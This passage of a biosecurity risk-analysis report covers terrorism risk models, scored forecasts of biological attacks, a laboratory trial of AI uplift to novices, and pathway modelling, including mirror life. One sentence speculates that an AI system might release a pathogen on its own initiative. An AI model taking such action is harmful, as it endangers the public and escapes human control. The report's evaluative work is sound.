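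Ezell, Bennett (who had managed the department's assessment), von Winterfeldt and colleagues developed the defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability, whether it concerns a flood or a terrorist, is conditional on what the analyst knows at the time. If the government adds a new protective measure, analysts can revise the probabilities. They added that the rival models also require knowledge nobody has, because they depend on knowing attackers' aims.

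The point about revision is correct. An event tree can represent an adaptive attacker if someone outside the tree works out how the attacker would adapt. In the example above, an expert who learned of the defence on route A and expected everyone to switch could raise B's share to 100%, and the event tree would then give 1.5%, the same result as the committee's kind of model. This is easy for one defence, but a government choosing which of ten measures to build has 1,024 possible packages to compare. The experts would have to reconsider attackers' choices for each one, and by the committee's count the 2006 tool already needed at least 5,448 distinct probabilities per agent.

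The point about attackers' aims is also strong, and assuming the worst case does not answer it. Assuming that an attacker will take the most damaging option means giving that option a probability of 100%. This can be a sensible rule for buying defences, because it guards against the worst result on the list. But as an estimate of risk it may be far too high, and it can direct money towards an attack that no real group wants to or could carry out.

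### When attackers know more than the analysts

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, went further than the committee, on which Brown had served. They argued that making an estimate can cause it to be wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns of the ranking. He avoids the top two, which the defenders will have prepared for, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to work, and picks the middle one, so the ranking turns out wrong because he learned of it. If he instead picks whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed, his choice makes the ranking correct, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

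Both cases require an attacker who can see the results, and the department's results were secret. Brown and Cox therefore gave another example in which the attacker only has to do some research. He can try one of two plans, a strong one with a 60% chance of success or a weak one with a 30% chance. Without any defence, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which saves 900,000 of those lives if the attacker uses that plan, or lightly against both, which saves 800,000 whichever plan the attacker uses.

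On these figures the attacker should pick the strong plan, so the defender should protect heavily against it. But suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether the strong plan will work. There is a 60% chance that he learns it will and goes ahead. Otherwise he falls back on the weak plan, which still has a 30% chance. The expected number of lives saved is then

heavy defence against the strong plan: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

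light defence against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The broader defence is now better, though by less than 7%. If the attacker could learn little from his research, the heavy defence would still be the right choice.

Past data can mislead for a similar reason. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the defender has records of earlier attempts at two kinds of attack (relabelled X and Y here) but doesn't know how skilled each attacker was.

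| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Y is easier for both groups, and X has the higher overall success rate only because skilled attackers mostly chose it. The defender, who sees only the bottom row, wrongly concludes that X is the greater weakness. If the defender strengthens the defence against X and attackers move to Y, each group's success rate will roughly double.

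Ezell objected that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. Both replies are right, but neither shows how common or how large the problem is in practice. A defender who does not know what the attacker has learned can still average over the possibilities. The 60% and 40% in the research example are such an average, and a defender who used them in an event tree would choose the broader defence.

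Brown and Cox accepted that analysts can and should model what an attacker might learn. Where nobody knows what the attacker could find out, they recommended listing the sets of probabilities that fit the evidence, rather than settling on one probability, and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across those sets. Analysts must still judge which sets to include, but a wrong guess about the attacker does less damage.

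Later work moved towards a compromise. In *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016) assumed that the defender looks for the best option, but did not assume that attackers do the same. They described the attacker's decision with conditional probabilities that reflect the defender's limited knowledge of attackers' motives and abilities. Rios and Rios Insua explored a related approach in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. The analyst models the attacker's decision while remaining uncertain about the attacker's aims, which produces a probability for each action. These probabilities are an output of the analysis, as the committee wanted, and express incomplete knowledge, as Ezell and his co-authors wanted.

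### What carries over to AI

The objections apply least to the chance that an attempt will succeed, which is the quantity AI evaluations come closest to measuring. Parnell, Smith and Moxley still saw a role for probabilistic analysis in assessing attackers' capabilities, the vulnerability of targets and the consequences of an attack. A laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues doesn't require guessing anyone's motives, and neither does a capability threshold.

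Even so, the success rate in a trial is not quite that of real attackers, because researchers assign participants to a task, while attackers decide whether and when to try. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who waits until the odds are good and so will succeed more often than an impatient one with the same skills. Their table also shows how pooled data can mislead. If an AI model draws more unskilled people into trying, the overall success rate could fall even though the model makes each of them more capable.

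The dispute applies in full once an AI risk model estimates expected harm, because the estimate depends on how many attempts attackers make and which routes they take. In the earlier example, before any new defence, an AI model that doubles route B's chance of success to 30% would raise the yearly risk from 1.85% to 2.3%, an increase of 24%, if attackers' choices stay fixed. If they all switch to B, the risk would rise to 3%, an increase of 62%. Safeguards can also change attackers' choices. Someone blocked by one company's filters may use another company's model or proceed without one, so the number of blocked requests is a poor measure of how much risk the filters remove.

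AI may also weaken one of DHS's better arguments, which was that terrorists probably could not work out which choices would do the most harm. A model that gave sound planning advice would make real attackers more like the well-informed opponent in the committee's calculations, although they would still have to carry out the plan.

The three-move model is harder to apply to AI. It needs a list of possible attacks and an estimate of the damage from each, which the department had for its 28 agents. People assessing what a new AI model makes possible may have no such list. The 2006 assessment ranked agents so that officials could prioritise some over others, and that ranking can easily become wrong if attackers switch agents. But an AI developer is often deciding whether to add safeguards that cover many routes at once. These resemble the broader defence in the example, which kept its value whichever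 route attackers chose.

The committee's complaint about relative figures applies to AI with little change. A finding that a model doubles a novice's chance of success could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 30% to 60%. A developer needs the absolute probabilities to know which.

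## How accurate have forecasts of biological attacks and of AI's help to novices been?

In the 2000s, US public figures and official bodies published several forecasts of biological attacks, and all their deadlines have passed. The accuracy of these forecasts depends heavily on their exact wording.

The Lemon–Relman committee repeated a forecast for 2020 from *Mapping the Global Future*, which the US National Intelligence Council published in December 2004. The council's chapter on terrorism is more cautious than the summary in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council report, which referred to a "major" attack. The chapter calls terrorist use of biological agents "likely" without specifying a minimum size for an attack. It says that terrorists "might" acquire such agents and that mass casualties "could" follow if they did. The council also expected most attacks to remain conventional.

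The forecast failed in the committee's version, because no biological attack by terrorists caused mass casualties before 2020. It was arguably right in the council's own words, because in 2013 two people in the United States separately mailed letters containing a toxin to President Obama and other officials. International law treats toxins as biological weapons, although nobody died and it is debatable whether either sender was a terrorist.

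The council's reasoning was weaker than its wording. It argued that biological attacks suited small, well-informed groups because the equipment could be compact, and that such attacks were "therefore" likely. This inferred what attackers would do from what they could do. The council did better when it extended existing trends in terrorists' behavior. It expected similar but more diffuse groups to displace al-Qaeda, and terrorists to take up drones, and both largely happened.

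In June 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, which collected estimates from more than 80 security specialists. Its headline figure was a risk of up to 70% that a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological attack would occur somewhere in the world within ten years. The typical estimate for a biological attack alone was well below 50%. By mid-2015 there had been no major biological attack, but a chemical attack outside Damascus in August 2013 had killed hundreds of people, which arguably fulfilled the headline forecast. The biological estimate is hard to fault, because it implied that an attack was less likely than not and none occurred.

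The boldest forecast came from a commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. In *World at Risk* (2008), the commission judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively and urgently. It considered a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one. No nuclear attack followed, and no biological attack on anything like the scale the commission feared. The Damascus attack doesn't fulfill the forecast, which was about terrorists.

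The condition about decisive action makes this forecast hard to score, since anyone defending it can say that the world did act. But in January 2010 the commission graded the US government's progress and gave it an F for its ability to respond to a biological attack fast enough to prevent mass casualties. That weakens the defence, because the attack didn't happen even though an important part of the action fell short by the commission's own standard.

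### How much the quiet years can tell us

A forecast of 60% loses some credibility if the event doesn't happen, but it isn't refuted, because that outcome had a 40% chance. Suppose one forecaster gave a 60% chance of an attack by 2013, another gave 5%, and we initially trusted them equally. After five years without an attack, our confidence that the first was right should fall from 50% to about 30%. If the two had said 5% and 1%, it would fall only to 49%.

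Three failed warnings do not count as three separate failures, because the periods they covered overlap and the same years without an attack would count against each of them.

A longer record is more informative. A better-than-even chance of an attack within five years implies a risk of at least 13% a year. If the risk of nuclear or biological terrorism had stayed at that level, the chance of no such attack in the seventeen years from 2009 to 2025 would have been less than 10%. The lack of attacks is therefore evidence that the commission's forecast was too high, but it barely helps distinguish between lower rates. The chance of no attack would have been 84% at a risk of 1% a year and 95% at 0.3%.

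Warnings can also change what they predict. A government that takes one seriously may disrupt a plot or make an attack less rewarding, and the forecast then looks wrong because it helped prevent the attack. Publicity can also make an attack more likely. In *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004), the journalist Alan Cullison published a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri from an al-Qaeda computer that Cullison had bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that they were easy to make. His remark shows that potential attackers pay attention to warnings, though not that warnings raised the risk overall.

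### The 2022 tournament

More recent forecasters have given explicit numbers, which are easier to score. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 experts in various fields and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a track record of accurate probability forecasts. They made predictions and tried to persuade one another.

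Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the biological risk specialists were generally more worried than the superforecasters. The table gives each group's median estimate for the period to 2100.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biological risk specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of people within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
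| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of people within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity was less than four times the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction was a hundred times as high. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that the specialists thought about one in three such catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in eighty. The groups therefore disagreed most about what would follow a catastrophe, and no past event can help settle that disagreement.

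The group of specialists was also small. Fourteen took the first survey, eight of them graduate students, and only seven took the last, which supplied the figures for the two worst outcomes. The institute had recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk, so its specialists probably worried more about catastrophe than most people in biosecurity do.

The participants also forecast particular routes to harm, and the two groups differed less on these. The specialists expected 3.4 attacks with biological weapons by 2050 that would each kill at least 1,000 people, and the superforecasters expected two. Both figures are high by historical standards. Williams counts one such attack in the twentieth century, by Japan against China during the Second World War, and no suspected case of anyone other than a state killing that many people this way.

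For attacks that would kill at least 100,000 people, the order reversed. The specialists' median forecast was zero, for both states and everyone else, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by others. The specialists' forecast seems hard to reconcile with the 10% chance they gave that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity. Different end dates may explain part of the mismatch, as may accidents, which the questions about weapons excluded. In a group this small, the median answer to each question may also come from a different person, so the medians may not be consistent with each other. Williams suggests that some forecasters may not have connected their estimates of total risk with those for particular routes, or that the specialists had in mind routes that nobody had asked about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own initiative.

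Much of the disagreement was about what to count. Some forecasters included only confirmed attacks, while others wanted to include attempts, suspected attacks, or cases in which someone would have used a weapon if they could have obtained one. Under the strictest rule, most kinds of biological attack have never happened. Natural epidemics have a longer record. Several teams calculated that if the historical rate of about 0.3% a year continued, there would be a 20% to 24% chance by 2100 of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. Both groups' final forecasts were far lower, mostly because they expected modern medicine to help.

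Most of these forecasts can't be scored for decades, but some of the tournament's short-range questions have been settled. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of 172 questions, which covered AI, climate technology and weapons. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. This reflects less badly on them than it may seem to, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's answers was substantially more accurate than individual answers, but it still didn't beat the simple trend.

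The participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risk, so knowing who forecast well through 2025 does little to help us choose between a 0.01% and a 1% chance of extinction.

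### Predicting the result of a laboratory trial

The laboratory trial run by Active Site, a research non-profit, provided a much faster test. In August 2025, while the trial was under way, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the result.

Hong and colleagues had set the novices a hard problem. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Three core tasks, which used low-risk materials, together simulated the work of producing a virus. The researchers told the novices what each task should achieve, but the novices had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves. The AI group used the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and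 OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

A novice who completed every task would still have been far from able to mount an attack, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project.

The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The table compares their median predictions, which Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, with the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

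| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Everyone's forecasts were too high, including those of the trial's designers, who had run pilot tests and consulted experts.

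The error was more serious for novices with AI than for novices with only the internet. If each novice with only the internet had a 12% chance of success, five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen about 9% of the time, so the forecast for that group may have been roughly right. If each novice with AI had a 27% chance, four or fewer successes among 77 would happen about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, a result that low would happen about once in 300. The forecasters knew that their medians might be wrong, so they would not have put the odds of such a result at one in a million, but the typical prediction for the AI group was clearly far too high.

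The trial provides much less evidence about how much AI helped. The forecasters' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is just within the trial's margin of error, which extends to 2.6. The results are therefore consistent with the prediction of a large proportional benefit, but not with the prediction that a quarter of novices with AI would succeed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

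Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, from 6.6% of participants succeeding to about 12%. They had chosen the number of participants expecting far more people to succeed. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, though it draws on much more information.

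One of the trial's three core tasks, routine work with living cells, was easier than expected. In the internet group, 55% of participants managed it, compared with 69% in the AI group. The task was supposed to be difficult because many specialists think laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily write down. The other two core tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. An overall forecast can therefore be too high even when the forecast for one stage is too low.

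### Who forecast the trial best?

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest away, but the evidence for this order is weak. None of the comparisons that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant by the usual standard. The nearest was between the virologists' forecasts for the AI group and everyone else's, where a gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. If the virologists really were less accurate, even though they know the work best, it may be because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it is for a beginner.

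Parry and colleagues also redrew their sample at random many times, a standard way to check how much a result depends on who took part. The same order appeared in more than 75% of the redraws. That is much more often than expected by chance, since three groups can come in six orders, but there is still considerable doubt about the order.

A bigger problem is that all 77 people were forecasting the same trial. When the result is very low, the group that tends to give low numbers will look most accurate, whatever its reasons. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters also expected less change than the experts did, which made them less accurate on AI progress. One simple explanation for both results is that superforecasters are slower to expect dramatic change, which would make them more accurate when little happens and less accurate when a technology moves fast.

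The virologists look better at predicting AI's proportional effect. Their medians of 30% and 40% imply that AI would multiply success by about 1.3, the smallest proportional gain implied by any group's published medians. The pooled model's estimate for the core tasks was also about 1.3. The match may be a coincidence, given how uncertain that estimate is, but it shows that the group that best predicts how many novices will succeed is not necessarily the best at predicting uplift.

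### What the result did to estimates of outbreak risk

Before the trial's result was known, the forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The fifteen forecasters who predicted the trial best had a similar median, 0.18%.

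Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

It makes sense that this estimate changed so little after a large surprise about novices. Such an outbreak could also come from states, trained scientists or laboratory accidents, none of which the trial tested. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, while the question was about 2028.

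The second set of answers also fell within a much narrower range, and Parry and colleagues suggest that the evidence caused this. But the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the result, and people often move their estimates towards the group's whether or not the group is right. The survey can't separate the two effects, so the narrower range is poor evidence of accuracy.

### AI reached expert level earlier than expected

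Experts had made the opposite mistake about the models' own abilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would reach various abilities and how each would change the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. One of these abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong.

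The median respondent to the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* thought AI models would match teams of virologists after 2030. The researchers then compared models with such teams and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, months after the survey. The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late.

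Part of the mistake was about what models could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* dates the first model to beat the median expert virologist on the test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to February 2024. That is a lower bar than matching a top team, but a model could already clear it before the survey. The respondents had no comparison with virologists to consult, because the researchers made theirs only afterwards. It is hard to predict when models will reach a given level without knowing how good current ones are, so regular testing may improve such forecasts more than better forecasters would.

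The models' expert-level scores were already public when people forecast the results of the laboratory trial in August 2025. Some forecasters may have overcorrected and assumed that a model that could outscore virologists on questions would help novices a great deal in the laboratory. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial and its write-up, makes a similar point in an essay for METR (2026), a group that tests AI models. He thinks the trial shows a lower risk from the AI of that time than most experts had inferred from test scores alone.

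Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out and make a poor analysis look sound. In a hypothetical case, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI reaches expert level by some date, and a 27% chance that a novice using such a model would succeed. The product is 2.7%. If AI is in fact certain to reach that level and the novice's real chance is 5%, the right answer is 5%. The forecaster's total is too low by a factor of less than two, although one input was wrong by a factor of ten and the other by a factor of more than five. Safeguards based on those inputs could still be badly wrong, so it helps to score each part of a forecast separately where possible.

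### Would newer models give a different result?

Active Site has said it intends to repeat its study, but no results from a repeat with 2026 models appear to be public as of early December 2026. In their second round of answers, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in one in 2030. Half of the predictions for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, very close to the result they had just seen.

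The 7% figure may be too low. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined transcripts of participants' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. A future trial could therefore find more uplift.

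For one core task, Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as getting past an early planning step that needed no laboratory skill. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks, they found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the practical work was as high as 41% among those with a workable plan. People who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so better advice wouldn't necessarily bring everyone else up to 41%. Still, bad advice accounted for a good part of what had looked like a lack of practical skill, and newer models can remove that kind of barrier.

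The trial may also have understated what people could do with the models of the time. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, and METR notes in its essay that users often take a while to learn what a new model can do. But participants who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months, because companies released four new leading models during this trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of a major biology benchmark, and he thinks finding enough skilled staff is the bigger obstacle. He also points out that the trial covered only novices. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts with new research would be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define.

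The forecasters have already said how a different result would change their forecast. If a 2026 repeat of the study found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the group using only the internet, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise to 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%.

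## What is gained by modelling particular pathways?

Active Site's laboratory trial could prove forecasters wrong because they had answered a precise question about tasks drawn from one route to harm. Hong and colleagues could not have designed the trial from a general worry that AI might help someone cause an outbreak. They needed a threat model to choose the tasks, although nobody had to predict that a real attacker would take that route.

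### What a written model makes possible

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They wrote that judging whether an AI system raises biological risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. They applied this standard to the studies available in late 2024. In one of the first, from 2023, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the study couldn't show what the chatbots had added. RAND later ran a similar exercise with 45 participants that included this comparison, and plans made with AI did not score significantly higher than those made with the internet alone.

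Both studies tested only planning. Peppin and colleagues compared the evidence with the chain of stages from intent to release, and found no study that linked better information to success at the later stages. A trial by Hong and colleagues has since tested some of the physical work in those stages. Peppin and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that AI models posed no immediate risk is out of date, because the models have improved so much, but they were right about this gap in the evidence.

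Writing a model down also shows where experts disagree. Suppose two specialists both think that an attempt on some route has a 1% chance of success. One thinks that half of attackers would produce a workable plan, but that only 2% of those would manage the practical work. The other thinks that 2% would produce a workable plan and that half of those would manage the practical work. If an AI model gave everyone a workable plan and changed nothing else, the first specialist should raise the estimate to 2% and the second to 50%, a 25-fold difference. Once they write out the stages, they can also see that it would help to give people a good plan for some harmless equivalent and count how many succeed.

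Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and reached a similar view. They think building a model is useful before anyone puts numbers into it, because the work makes assumptions explicit and shows where evidence is missing. They also expect the field to need several models of the same risk. Similar results from models built on different assumptions would give some reason for confidence. If the totals differ widely but the possible safeguards rank in the same order in every model, a government can still choose a safeguard.

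Modelling a pathway can also show where safeguards would be effective. Touzet and colleagues adapt several engineering tools to AI, including the fault tree, which starts from a harm and works backwards to the smallest combinations of events that would be enough to cause it. If every combination includes the same step, blocking that step blocks every route in the diagram. An analyst can't find such a step from test scores alone. Touzet and colleagues complain that current attempts to quantify AI risk depend more on what is available to measure than on which stages matter. Whether anyone can reliably quantify those stages is a separate problem.

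*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk both by its broad features and as a step-by-step pathway. Broad features, such as whether someone intends the harm, suggest safeguards that apply widely, such as checking customers' identities and protecting AI models from theft, while a pathway suggests safeguards for one scenario. But broad labels are easy to get wrong. The paper puts biological risks in one class with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, and describes the harm as mostly confined to those directly involved. That can't be right for an outbreak, which would spread to people with no connection to the attacker or the original target. Tracing even a rough pathway from release to harm would have revealed the mistake.

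### Can a set of routes be complete?

The obvious weakness of a pathway model is that it may omit other pathways to harm. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. One company, xAI, had published an account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and identified five points at which its models should withhold help. Stelling and colleagues objected that this was "only one pathway" to harm, and asked xAI to justify any belief that it had considered all the relevant ones.

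The reviewers also called xAI's account the leading practice in the industry, because it was the only risk model of its kind they found in the policies. Meta had published threat scenarios, but in less detail. The reviewers could object to xAI's route only because the company had published it.

A more worrying gap is that none of the twelve companies the reviewers assessed scored above 10% for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk before releasing a model. Meta did better for the period after release because it holds workshops with experts to look for new threats, but nine of the twelve scored 10% or less for that period as well. The scores are for 2025 policies, and at least one company, Anthropic, has since replaced its policy. As the Lemon–Relman committee feared, a company that models known routes and never searches for others may come to assume that its list covers every danger.

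Probably no company could do what the reviewers asked of xAI at the level of specific routes. Jackson and colleagues report that there are no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts share a detailed catalogue of attackers' methods, and biology has no equivalent. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on the risk. Adding detail to the routes already on the list doesn't account for the missing ones. Workshop participants also doubted that very detailed models were worthwhile with so little data, and warned that such models could give a false sense of accuracy.

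One sound route is enough to show that an AI model needs safeguards, but no list of harmless-looking routes can show that it needs none, because analysts may have missed others. Suppose a regulator will accept no more than a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe. If three modelled routes add up to 0.6%, the risk is already over the limit, and any missed routes would only increase it. If the three add up to 0.4%, the risk looks acceptable, but missed routes that add a little over 0.1% would put it over the limit.

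Even the first conclusion assumes that the three estimates are not too high, since otherwise their partial total may not be a lower bound. Forecasters did overestimate how many novices with AI would succeed in the laboratory.

An "everything else" entry, like the one suggested for reactor accidents, makes any list of routes formally complete. It can also justify spending on defences that work against many routes. Analysts can check the entry later, because if they discover a new route that is more likely than the total probability they assigned to unknown routes, that probability was too low.

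But "everything else" has no stages, so nobody can design a test for it or decide where to put a safeguard. People also tend to underestimate its probability. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. When the diagram left out several of the main branches, people should have moved all the probability of those branches to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

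Broader descriptions are easier to make complete. Nobody can list every route to a deliberate outbreak, but every route has a planning phase and a physical phase, and a safeguard on a step that all routes share does not require the full list. However, a very broad stage gives researchers little guidance about what to test.

### The warning about mirror life

Scientists recently recognised mirror life as a hazard that almost everyone had overlooked. The term refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Immune systems, natural predators and most medicines depend on the shapes of natural molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape all of them.

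For years, specialists considered mirror bacteria a promising goal. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria emerged as a compelling contender, according to a 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts that public funders in the United States, China and Europe all supported work toward creating them. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later suspected that nobody had seriously examined the threat, and he grew more worried as he read across several fields, according to the *MIT Technology Review* article.

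In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report, arguing that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that it would be safe. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* lists Relman, who had co-chaired the 2006 National Academies committee, among the authors. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the 38 had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. One was the lead author, Kate Adamala, who had been a principal investigator on a US grant for mirror-cell research. She and another author, John Glass, told fellow biologists in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that creating mirror bacteria was not worth the risk.

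Mirror life does not exist yet. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) say in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create it in the next ten to 30 years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy research institute, contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which were already in use when experts raised the alarm and which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria appear to offer little benefit to anyone, so there is less to lose by giving them up.

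Researchers and institutions have responded in several ways:

- Researchers discussed the risks at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, and later at meetings in Manchester, Paris and Singapore. The specialists writing for Think Global Health knew of no remaining research that aimed to create mirror bacteria.
- A set of slides on the National Academies' website, *Mirror life* (2025), called for global governance and recommended that nobody create mirror life.
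- In July 2026, RAND published a strategy to prevent its creation "by anyone, anywhere". In the full report, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urge the United States to commit to not developing it, even if it suspects that others are doing so. They want work on legislation and treaties to proceed in parallel, because both take a long time.
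- The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026, according to the Russian-language news site KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"). The same article reports that British government advisers stressed how uncertain the consequences are.

The restraint so far has been mostly voluntary. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes it to five conditions: the field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, no commercial money had been invested, the community was small, no state had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. Few technologies meet all five, and general-purpose AI meets almost none.

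### Could other biologists have foreseen it?

Before the warning became public, Esvelt ran a small experiment, which he reported in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025). He tested whether an AI model could help biologists who had not heard of the danger to recognise it. Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released the mirror version of a common bacterium. Esvelt randomly assigned ten to use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 as well as web search, and two to use web search alone. Copies of the same AI model graded the answers out of 100 by how closely they matched the technical report.

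For comparison, Esvelt also graded a 2010 magazine article on a related idea. He questioned two AI models himself, trying not to reveal what he knew, and had their summaries graded in the same way.

| Source of the answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet 3.5 and web search (average) | 28.5 |
| Two biologists with web search only (average) | 43.5 |
| Magazine article from 2010 | 36 |
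| Sonnet 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

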